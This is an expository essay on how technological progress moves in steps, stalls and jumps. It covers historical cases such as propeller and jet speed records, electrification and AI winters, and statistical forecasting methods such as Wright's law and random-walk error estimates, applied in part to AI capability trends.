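In 2005, Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) reports that they found performance rose in steps, with little improvement in between. Many managers expected a single S-curve, and one who took the first flat stretch for the top of that curve might have abandoned a technology just before its next step.

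*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting method called Step And Wait. The model predicts how long performance will stay flat, how big the next improvement will be, how long the next wait will last, and so on. It estimates each technology's typical step and wait from both that technology's history and the histories of the others, which helps when a technology is new. It can also use information such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies.

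The estimates varied widely. Incandescent lamps improved by about 12% every 20 years, while inkjet printers improved about two and a half times about every two years. The researchers also found that newer technologies tended to improve in larger steps, with shorter waits between them.

To test the model, Sood and colleagues hid the last five years of data for 25 technologies, mostly lighting, displays, printers, computer memory, data transmission and batteries. They compared its forecasts with those of eight other methods. The table gives the median error on a natural-log scale, where 0.13 means an error of about 14% and 0.45 means about 57%.

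| Method | Using past performance | Using other information too |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | |
| Gupta (stepwise) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic (S-curve) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass (S-curve) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz (S-curve) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II (stepwise) | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential, as in Moore's law | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | | 0.55 |

Step And Wait had the lowest error. Forecasting no improvement for five years (second row) beat every smooth curve that used only past performance. When waits between improvements are long, a curve that rises every year will often be wrong.

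Step And Wait's advantage was less clear in other comparisons. When the researchers expressed errors as a percentage of performance, the version with extra information only tied with three of the smooth curves. It was the best or joint best method for ten of the 25 technologies. For optical fiber, which had some of the largest and most frequent steps, its error was 1.21, against 0.77 for the exponential. Step And Wait may not be the most accurate model for a technology that improves as fast as AI.

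M'Hamdi and Jeong found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset of 1.74 million records of electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the value that only the best 1% of products exceeded. They defined an advance as a rise of more than about 26% between observations. They found that 77.8% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, 79.3% of the improvement came in the first year on average.

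The second figure probably exaggerates how concentrated progress is. M'Hamdi and Jeong considered only periods whose first year had a large gain, so that year would supply more than a third of the period's gain even if yearly gains were random. Their measure also never falls, so if an odd batch of products pushes it up one year, later years show no gain until something exceeds the new high.

They then used 204 capabilities to test whether jumps could be forecast. Adding information about the range of products on sale and competition between manufacturers did not improve forecasts based only on the history of the best products, so knowing that progress comes in steps doesn't necessarily help predict the next step.

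### The case for gradual progress

Other scholars see technological change as an accumulation of small improvements. Sood and colleagues cite the historian George Basalla, who argued that invention is far more a social process than the work of a few geniuses. In *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, Park and Magee (2016) cite research in which the performance of every technology studied improved exponentially over the long run, and suggest that apparent jumps may come from gaps in the data. A technology whose performance doubled every year but was recorded only every five years would appear to jump 32-fold between records.

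Missing data explains some jumps. AI Impacts measured jumps equal to more than a thousand years of progress at the previous rate for two cotton gins before Whitney's, but thought these could easily have appeared because it didn't know about other early gins. Missing data can't explain the jump from TNT to the first nuclear weapon, however, so Park and Magee go too far in concluding that nobody has shown a reliable jump in performance.

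The two sides disagree mostly because they measure different things. A record stays flat until someone breaks it, so a chart of records always has steps if the data are detailed enough. The average product changes more slowly. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's data, the median share of products that came within 25% of the best was only 1.46%. As buyers gradually replace old products, the average can rise steadily even when the record doesn't change.

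Costs can also fall smoothly because many separate steps add up. A machine might have 20 parts that initially cost the same, with engineers halving the cost of two different parts each year for ten years. Each part's cost drops only once, but the machine's cost falls every year by 5% of its original level. Economists have assembled cost records for 53 technologies and found fairly steady long-run declines in many of them.

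*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies the same reasoning to AI. When overall progress is the sum of many contributions that are at least partly independent, their jumps tend to average out. The argument fails if one change improves most of them at once.

A critic of Sempere's post objected that a smooth trend on a chart may not matter much to the people affected. A few specialists might have watched a number rise for years, while everyone else encountered the result suddenly. The critic asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. The objection is a good reason to be careful about what a smooth trend implies for society, but the trend is just as useful for forecasting the measure itself.

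### Turning the record into a starting probability

A starting probability, or base rate, is the chance a forecaster would give an event before looking at the details of the case. In the trends that AI Impacts studied, the chance of a large robust jump averaged about 0.1% a year, the same as Sempere's estimate for a random technology. That is about 1% over ten years.

Sempere then adjusted the figures for AI, partly because the language model GPT-3 had seemed like a possible jump. He estimated a 30% chance that AI would have a large robust jump at some point and, if so, about a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. Together these give about a 5.5% chance over ten years. Sempere admitted that the adjustment was not principled. It raised the probability more than fivefold, so it affects the estimate more than anything in the historical data does.

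A low base rate for jumps can also be falsely reassuring when the measure is already rising fast, because the historical studies measure a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings. A jump that size would take a two-hour horizon to nearly 290,000 hours, or more than 140 years of full-time work. A sudden tenfold rise would make most forecasts badly wrong, but it equals less than two years of progress, so AI Impacts wouldn't count it. A reader of Sempere's post similarly calculated that a secret project spending 10,000 times as much as the AI projects of the day would have put computing power less than four years ahead of its trend.

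Heninger's figures include 18 plateaus in about 460 years of progress, a rate of roughly 4% a year. If the risk is the same every year, a measure that is now improving has about an 18% chance of entering a plateau within five years and a 33% chance within ten. These are reasonable starting points for a forecaster who knows nothing else, but the count includes no plateau shorter than five years. The chance of a one- or two-year pause, which could spoil a short-range forecast, must be higher.

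The chance of seeing a large jump also depends on how many measures a forecaster follows. Someone who follows 50 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a large jump over ten years, has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. If they notice the jump first and then judge it by the 1% figure, they will think it far more surprising than it is.

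## Finding what makes progress uneven

The historical rates, such as a 4% chance each year of entering a plateau, treat all technologies alike. A forecaster who knows what causes stalls and jumps can adjust these rates for a particular case. Historians, economists and engineers have proposed several causes. Some leave signs that a forecaster could measure in advance, while others mostly help explain the past.

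### Designs that run out of room

In October 1934 an Italian seaplane set a speed record of 440 miles per hour. It needed two 12-cylinder engines, set back to back, with a combined 2,800 horsepower, according to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*. Over the previous 11 years the record had risen by about 16 mph a year. In the next four and a half years it rose by only 29 mph in total.

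Propeller planes were approaching physical limits. The power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed, so the same plane would have needed about 7,300 horsepower to reach 606 mph. Propellers also waste more of the engine's power as their tips, which move faster than the plane, near the speed of sound. *The Effect of Compressibility on Eight Full-Scale Propellers* reports that, during take-off and climb, losses began at tip speeds of 0.5 to 0.7 times the speed of sound. *Investigation of the NACA 4-(5)(08)-03 Two-Blade Propeller* (Delano and Carmel, 1949) reports wind-tunnel tests of another propeller, whose maximum efficiency fell from 88% at a forward speed of 0.71 times the speed of sound to a little over 56% at 0.925.

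A jet engine needs no propeller. In November 1945 a British jet, the Gloster Meteor, raised the official speed record to 606 mph from the 469 mph set in 1939. Piston-engined planes have gained little speed since, and one that reached 531 mph in 2017 was only 13% faster than the 1939 record.

The economist Devendra Sahal had a general explanation for such changes. He argued that engineers work from one basic design for years, refining it and scaling it up or down. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010) quotes his observation that a change in size "beyond a certain point requires changes in its form and structure". If an aircraft designer doubles every dimension, the weight rises eightfold but the wing area only fourfold. Each square foot of wing then has to carry twice the load, and eventually the design has to change. Similarly, the search for smaller parts in computing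 led from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

The new design may be no better at first. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the earliest turbojets produced about 1.5 pounds of thrust per pound of engine, about the same as piston engines with propellers. They were better only at high speeds. America's first jet fighter reached 410 mph, which the best piston-engined fighters could beat. Anyone who judged jets by comparing that prototype with the best existing planes would have dismissed them.

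Switching to jets did not produce an immediate jump in the record either. By AI Impacts' formula, the Meteor was only about three and a half years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found just one jump of more than ten years, in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph, equal to 19 years of progress at the old pace. Even this jump looks less surprising with unofficial flights included, since a rocket plane had reached 891 mph in 1947.

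AI Impacts also found that the average pace rose from 16 mph a year to 129. The second figure includes the jump itself. Without the jump, the pace from 1956 to 1965 was about 103 mph a year, still more than six times the old one. AI Impacts (2019) found a similar change in land speed records, from 1.8 to 164 mph a year, at around the time of the first jet-propelled car. In both cases, a forecaster who knew that a new design was coming could have expected faster progress but not predicted when it would start. The air record then stalled again, rising by only 123 mph between 1965 and 1976, and nobody has officially broken it since.

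The explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that a design is exhausted is that progress has stopped. The propeller case avoids this because engineers measured the loss of efficiency separately from the speed records. In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) argue that strategy, not physics, limits long-term performance. They compare two electric-car companies that relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built stations to swap the batteries then available, sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013 after raising more than $1 billion. Tesla kept developing the technology, starting with a luxury car whose buyers could bear the cost. One company's stall therefore needn't mean that a technology is exhausted, but physical limits still matter, since no business strategy would have made a propeller efficient near the speed of sound.

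The AI equivalent of the wind-tunnel test is to measure, for each training method, how much models improve with each tenfold increase in computing power. Falling returns from one method would be a warning sign. But the field already has several methods, and someone who studied only pretraining would have missed the gains from reinforcement learning. A forecast of a general stall needs evidence that the methods that could replace the fading one are also nearing their limits.

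### The slowest part

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a system that lags behind and holds back the rest. The term comes from the military, where it means a section of the front line that has fallen behind the advance on either side. Hughes's best-known example was the early supply of electricity. Thomas Edison's first New York power station opened in 1882 and supplied direct current at about 110 volts. It could economically serve only customers within about a mile, because the wires lost too much energy as heat over longer distances.

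The power lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy. Edison's system had no cheap way to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for customers, so better generators alone would not have done much to extend its reach. Transformers could change the voltage cheaply with alternating current, and American engineers were demonstrating them by 1886. Ten years later, a line carried power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

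Fixing one weak part of a technology often exposes another. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called these chains of fixes compulsive sequences. In an example that Sood and colleagues cite, high-speed steel made better cutting tools possible, and engineers then had to build sturdier machines to drive them. Progress can therefore be uneven even if engineers work steadily, because they must keep switching to a different part.

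*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) turned this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a technology has components, each with its own cost. For each attempt at improvement, a computer picks one component and draws new random costs for it and for every component that depends on it. It keeps the new costs only if their total is lower than before.

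The simplest version has a single component whose cost lies between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a random draw has a probability c of being lower, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. Each halving therefore means the next one takes about twice as many draws to find. After t draws, the average cost is 1/(1 + t).

If a change affects several components, their new costs must be lower in total, and the chance of this shrinks faster as the technology improves. After many attempts m,

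cost ∝ m^(−α), with α = 1/(γd*)

where γ is the difficulty of finding a cheaper version of one component, and d* is the complexity of the design. If every component affects the same number of components, counting itself, d* is that number. When γ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts in total if d* is 1, but eight times as many if d* is 3. The case of γd* = 3 matches a common finding in industry, that costs fall by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles.

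Real designs have unequal links. A component can improve when the computer picks either that component or another one that affects it. The easiest route is through whichever of these affects the fewest components. The component whose easiest route is hardest improves slowest and eventually accounts for most of the cost. In symbols,

d* = maxᵢ minⱼ dⱼ

where dⱼ is the number of components that j affects, and j runs over all those that affect component i, including i itself.

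The number of slow components determines whether progress is smooth. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. In one design, four components tied for slowest, so good and bad luck averaged out and costs fell fairly steadily. In another, one component was much harder to improve than the rest, so costs stayed flat for long periods and fell sharply on the rare occasions when an attempt to improve that component succeeded. Unequal connections between components caused these stalls and sudden gains, while dense connections alone slowed progress without making it erratic.

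The part of the model about speed has some support. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, studied 27 technologies that had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They counted six words, such as "prevent" and "overcome", in about 100 of each technology's most-cited patents to estimate how much its components interfered with one another. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation was 0.56, so the word counts accounted for about 31% of the variation in pace. In 20 random subsets of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

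Their study did not test whether unequal connections make progress uneven. Superconductors had one of the lowest word counts, yet their record temperature rose slowly for decades before jumping in 1987. This shows that a technology with few interactions can still progress unevenly. But one case can't refute the model, especially since the word counts measure average interference and the model's stalls depend on how unequal the links are.

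The model also assumes that attempts are random and that the design never changes, whereas engineers learn from experience. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes this and similar models for ignoring the exchange between science and technology. To apply the model, a forecaster would need to map a real technology's components and find a measure of attempts, such as spending or cumulative production.

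Lagging parts are easier to look for than the formula suggests. The main sign is that one part takes up a growing share of the time, cost or failures, while improvements elsewhere hardly change the total. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 90 of them. However fast AI gets at that work, the project will still take at least ten hours, so progress will seem to stall. Once the 90 hours have shrunk to one, the project takes 11 hours. If AI then learns to do the remaining ten hours of work in one, the total falls to two.

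Something like this could be happening in AI research now. OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests useful. A shortage of good training data could also come to hold back progress. If such weaknesses persist, AI might speed up whole projects much less than its best test scores suggest, then later speed them up abruptly when a weakness disappears.

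### Changes in everything around the technology

Factories took about 40 years to make good use of electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how a steam engine drove the machines in a typical late-19th-century factory through long overhead shafts and belts. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share didn't reach about half until around 1920.

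Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and new skills, and owners had little reason to scrap factories that still made money. David found that the spread of these smaller motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

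Reorganizing can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 items a week, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the factory. Output falls to 900 items, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are doing useful work. If the new layout allows 1,200 items a week, productivity then rises to 20% above its starting point. In a 2021 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting such hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software would raise American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9% over the official figure.

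Some evidence points to a J-curve for AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI reduced productivity in the short run, especially at older firms, but early adopters later grew faster. The later gains are less certain because they apply only to firms that survived. The data also predate today's language models, which many people can use without new machinery, so the dip might now be shorter.

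The same kind of delay can occur before most buyers adopt a technology. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied ten technologies from 40 years of semiconductor lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that each new technology performed better than its predecessor. Industry roadmaps typically expected new technologies to enter the mainstream within three to five years, but more often than not they took about twice as long, and many never succeeded.

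Adner and Kapoor found that a new technology's own performance explained only a small part of how quickly it replaced an old one. Speed depended more on whether other necessary products and services were ready, and on whether manufacturers could still improve the old technology. Hybrid cars spread faster than electric cars because they could use existing filling stations, while better engines and fuels made ordinary petrol cars harder to replace. Substitution should be fastest when the new technology needs few other new products or services and the old one has little room to improve.

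Of the causes here, this one perhaps gives forecasters the most practical checks, since they can see that charging stations are missing before anyone buys the cars. For AI, they might check whether a company's records are in a form that agents can use, who reviews the agents' work and who pays for their mistakes. But these delays affect AI's use much more directly than its abilities. The time horizon could keep doubling while productivity hardly changed, and a forecast of one would then be a poor forecast of the other.

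### Large inventions and the small ones that follow

The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished macroinventions, radical ideas with no clear precedent, from microinventions, the small improvements that make them useful. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he compared technologies to species, which, according to one theory in biology, change little for long periods and then change rapidly. A macroinvention makes many microinventions possible. As people use up the best of them, progress slows until another macroinvention appears.

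The steam engine shows why both kinds of invention matter. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 could pump water out of mines, but early versions burned roughly 45 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour of work. By the 1770s John Smeaton had reduced this to under 20 pounds, mainly by improving the engine's proportions and construction. James Watt's separate condenser, which avoided repeatedly heating and cooling the cylinder, roughly halved that figure. By the 1840s, after many further improvements, good pumping engines in Cornwall needed about three pounds.

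Most of this fifteenfold gain came long after the original invention. The steam engine's history also shows how hard the two types can be to separate. Watt's condenser was both a new idea and an improvement to an existing engine. *Technology development* (1983) uses the steam engine as an example of evolutionary steps, which it contrasts with rare breakthroughs like the transistor. Such breakthroughs often depend on knowledge from a quite different field.

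Mokyr's theory explains why a burst of small improvements might follow a large invention. It is much less useful for explaining when the large invention will arrive, and Mokyr did not think that economic conditions could explain this well. The theory also merely restates the record if a forecaster calls an invention large because many improvements followed it. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to identify the large invention by its novelty before seeing its results.

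A better use of the theory is to estimate how much an existing invention can still improve. For a steam engine, a forecaster can compare the coal it burns with the minimum that physics allows. Most AI skills have no known limit of this kind. The transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, might count as a macroinvention that later developers have refined. But a forecaster who knew this still wouldn't know whether the small improvements will continue for another two years or another 20.

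### Waves of money and attention

AI research has gone through two periods of disappointment and reduced funding, known as AI winters. The first followed very confident predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Researchers had also promised useful machine translation within a few years of a public demonstration in 1954.

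By 1966 the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation. That year, a committee advising the government concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding then stopped. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The British government ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. The US defense research agency DARPA also made large cuts, including to a speech-recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University that had been receiving about $3 million a year.

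Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which applied rules that engineers had collected from human specialists. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse, and DARPA started a program the next year that spent about $1 billion over a decade. But expert systems were costly to update and often failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. DARPA cut its spending on AI again, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

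Technical failure came before the funding cuts in both winters, so the cuts didn't start the stalls, but they probably deepened and prolonged them. The cuts didn't affect every measure of progress. The best chess programs kept improving steadily through the second winter. They could run on ordinary computers, which kept getting faster regardless of AI budgets.

Today's leading models are much more exposed because training them takes enormous amounts of computing power. Progress could slow even without any cuts. Suppose a technology follows the McNerney model and the number of attempts made each year has been doubling annually, so that the total ever made has also been doubling. If the yearly number stops growing, the next doubling of the total will take two years, the one after that four and the next eight. With α at one-third, each doubling lowers costs by about 21%, so a reduction that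 used to take one year would take two, then four, then eight.

This makes the growth of spending a better warning sign than its level. A forecaster can also check how many investors the field depends on and whether they were promised specific results by specific dates. Funding is most at risk when a few investors provide most of it and a promised date is close. These signs can show that the field is vulnerable, but not when investors will lose patience. In the mid-1960s, someone who correctly thought the promises were unrealistic might still have waited almost a decade for the British cuts.

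### One case, several explanations

The jet engine fits all five explanations. Propellers were losing efficiency near the speed of sound. The main lagging part of the new engine was combustion. Hans von Ohain, the German engineer whose engine powered the first jet plane, ran it on hydrogen in 1937 but needed two more years to make it burn ordinary fuel. The Americans caught up partly because a complementary technology was ready. General Electric already had compressors and heat-resistant turbines from its work on turbochargers, which use exhaust gases to pump air into piston engines. Invention & Technology calls those two components two-thirds of a turbojet. The turbojet was also a radical invention, which Ohain and Frank Whittle in Britain developed separately while experts favored piston engines. By the end of 1939, as war began, the German air force was paying for four substantial jet-engine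 programs.

If every theory fits a case after the fact, the case can't show which theory would have helped a forecaster beforehand. In 1935 a forecaster could have predicted trouble for propeller planes, because measurements showed that propellers lost efficiency at high tip speeds and that each new speed record needed much more power. Whittle had applied for a patent on the turbojet in 1930, so a well-informed forecaster could also have named a possible replacement. But no one could have predicted from this evidence that the first official jet record would come in 1945, let alone that the jump would come in 1956.

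A forecaster who expects AI to stall can apply the same standard by naming the cause, choosing a measurement that would reveal it and saying what result would count against that explanation. Someone who thinks a lack of good judgment is holding back AI research, for example, could track the share of an agent's proposed experiments that scientists accept. If that share rises sharply and projects still take as long as before, something else is probably the bottleneck.

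## Fitting a trend and stating its error

Forecasters can rarely estimate a date just from knowing what causes stalls and jumps, so they usually fit a trend to a measure's past values and extend it. They also need to know how far off the extended trend is likely to be. Researchers have studied this by making thousands of forecasts for technologies whose later history they already knew.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

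Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = a × e^(−bt)

where t is the time in years, a is the starting cost and b sets the pace.

Wright's law relates cost to production instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, described how airplanes became cheaper to build as manufacturers gained experience. In symbols,

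cost = a × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production (the total number ever made), a is now the cost of the first unit, and w sets how quickly cost falls as x grows. If w is 0.38, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. McNerney's model of linked components leads to a law of the same form, with attempts at improvement in place of production. Wright himself considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* points out. Later researchers applied the law to technologies whose designs changed a great deal.

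*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. It used hindcasts, fitting each rule only to the data available by a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on yearly production did worse over short periods. Another rule, which combined time and cumulative production, matched past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. They saw this as overfitting, which happens when a formula has so many adjustable parts that it fits random variation in the data as well as the trend.

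Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how erratic a technology has been than from choosing between Moore's law and Wright's law.

The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws might perform alike. If cumulative production grows exponentially, a cost that falls steadily with production also falls steadily with time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give figures for solar modules. In continuously compounded rates, cumulative production grew by about 32% a year, and w was 0.38. Multiplying the two gives a price fall of 12% a year, which matches the actual trend. The paper also shows that cumulative production tends to grow smoothly because it is a sum over many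 years, so one unusual year changes it little.

The two laws give different forecasts if production growth changes. If the growth of cumulative solar production halved to 16% a year, Wright's law would predict price falls of 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 12%. A government considering a subsidy needs a law like Wright's, which links costs to production, but such a law helps only if production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues caution that nobody has established this, and lower prices may partly cause the growth in production, since they increase sales. Experience also doesn't guarantee lower costs. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) notes that the cost of nuclear reactors has risen over time, and that forecasters must also decide whether experience with one version of a technology lowers the cost of others.

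AI has no obvious equivalent of cumulative production, although the total computing power used for training might serve as one. A forecast based on time alone assumes that such inputs will keep growing roughly as they have. A forecaster who states that assumption can use Moore's law, which is simpler than a rule based on cumulative production and nearly as accurate.

### A trend in which shocks accumulate

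The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs. This treats any departure from the line as temporary, so even if the latest cost is 20% above the line, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a different model, a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

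Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is its average change per year, which is negative when costs are falling, and nₜ is a random shock. The volatility K is the standard deviation of the shocks, or roughly their typical size. Each year starts from where the previous one ended, so a shock that raises the cost by 20% also raises the forecast for every later year by 20%. Later shocks may cancel the rise, but the model has no tendency to return the cost to its earlier trend.

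To forecast τ years ahead, the method adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel in the sum of those changes, so the estimate depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. Measuring weekly instead of yearly would improve the estimate of volatility, but only a longer history can improve the estimate of drift.

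The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and each adds K² to the variance (the average squared error), or τK² over τ years. The estimated drift may also be wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

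Suppose a technology has a volatility of 0.1, or shocks of about 10% a year, and 20 past changes on record. Five years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is 0.1² × (5 + 25/20). The standard deviation is therefore 0.25, which corresponds to costs about 28% above the forecast. Twenty years ahead, both terms in the parentheses equal 20, and the standard deviation of 0.63 corresponds to costs nearly 90% above the forecast. Over short periods, most of the error comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot remove. Beyond 20 years in this example, most of it comes from not knowing the true pace.

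The forecaster also has to estimate K, and a short history can make a technology look steadier than it is. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which gives large errors a higher probability. With only five past changes, this substitution doubles the expected squared error.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on yearly costs, or sometimes prices, for chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. For the remaining 53, they made every forecast they could up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five past changes, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could compare errors across products as different as milk and transistors.

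The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks were not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another, and so did a slow year, a pattern called autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by making each year's shock include a fraction θ of the random influence from the year before. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well across the whole 20 years. For forecasts well into the future that use a long history, Lafond and colleagues give an approximate correction to the variance,

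(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

which is about 1.9 when θ is 0.63. The error range becomes 38% wider.

The researchers chose that value of θ to match the forecast errors. When they estimated θ from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, although the records were too short for precise estimates. The higher value may therefore be making up for other faults in the model, such as changes in the underlying trend. It is still useful as a practical correction, because the stated errors would have been much too small without it.

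The hindcast errors also shrank as the researchers increased the number of past changes from four to 16, the most they could use while keeping a reasonable number of technologies. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few records were long enough to test this.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. A straight-line fit gave

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement)

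and accounted for 87% of the variation in volatility. At one extreme, the measure for American milk production improved by 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02. At the other, DNA sequencing had a drift of 0.84 and a volatility of 0.83 on the log scale. Transistors were steadier than the fit would suggest, with a drift of 0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Farmer and Lafond had not expected this relationship. They suggested that investors might accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast improvement might magnify fluctuations.

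These tests are easier than real forecasting because the researchers used each technology's full history to decide whether it was improving, which nobody could have done at the time. They dropped 13 technologies, including American nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence about errors in pace among technologies that did improve, but much weaker evidence about the risk of getting the direction wrong.

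### A solar forecast and its result

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They had data on 33 past price changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Extending the drift to 2030 gives a central price of about 15 cents per watt. The error formula, with the allowance for autocorrelation, gives a standard deviation of 1.03 on the log scale. The 95% range therefore runs from about two cents to $1.18.

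They put the chance that the price of solar modules would be at least as high in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. With independent shocks, the same calculation would have given 1.3%. Either way, a forecaster could be fairly confident that modules would get cheaper, but the top of the 95% range was about 60 times the bottom.

By the end of 2025, modules cost nine cents per watt, according to ITRPV (2026), an annual roadmap from the solar industry. That is roughly six or seven cents in 2013 money, about a quarter of the central forecast of 25 cents for 2025. The forecast missed by about 1.6 standard deviations, which is within the 95% range. Without the allowance for autocorrelation, the miss would have been 2.2 standard deviations and fallen outside that range.

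One result is only weak evidence for or against the model, especially since the two price series may not be fully comparable. Prices also reflect more than technology. ITRPV attributes the steep fall in 2024 partly to overcapacity, and in 2025 the price rose by about a cent. ITRPV finds that from 1976 to 2025 the price fell by 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments. But *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) describes the cost of solar power as beginning to stabilize and projects that it will fall more slowly until 2035. A model with a constant drift can't predict such a slowdown.

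The same arithmetic can give the chance that one technology will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose cost had no trend. If solar's cost fell 10% a year, it would take about 11 years to catch up, so the chance that solar would be cheaper reached 50% in 2024. If the competitor's cost were more erratic, that date would stay the same, but an early or late crossing would be more likely.

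### Direction and date in a worked example

The model also gives a range of dates for reaching a target. Suppose the score on a hypothetical AI measure gains 0.2 doublings a month on average, which is a doubling every five months, with a monthly volatility of 0.4 doublings. A forecaster wants to know when the score will have risen by five doublings, or 32-fold.

If d is the distance to the target, the date when a random walk first reaches it has

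mean = d/μ

standard deviation = √(dK²/μ³)

The mean is 5/0.2, or 25 months, and the standard deviation is √(5 × 0.16/0.008), or 10 months. The distribution has a longer tail of late dates than of early ones. The measure has a 10% chance of reaching the target within about 14 months and a 10% chance of taking more than 38.

These figures assume that the forecaster knows the true drift. A drift estimated from 24 monthly changes has a standard error of 0.4/√24, or about 0.08 doublings a month. The average arrival time would be 42 months if the drift were one standard error lower and 18 months if it were one standard error higher. If monthly changes were as strongly autocorrelated as the yearly ones in the hindcasts, the standard deviation of the arrival time for a known drift would rise from 10 months to about 14.

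Forecasting the direction is much easier. After 25 months the expected gain is five doublings. With a known drift, the standard deviation is 0.4 × √25, or two doublings, so a result with no gain would be 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The table gives the chance of no gain over different periods. The last column uses the error formula and Student's t. Neither column allows for autocorrelation.

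| Months ahead | Average gain, in doublings | Chance of no gain, drift known | Chance of no gain, drift estimated from 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 31% | 31% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 11% | 14% |
| 12 | 2.4 | 4% | 9% |
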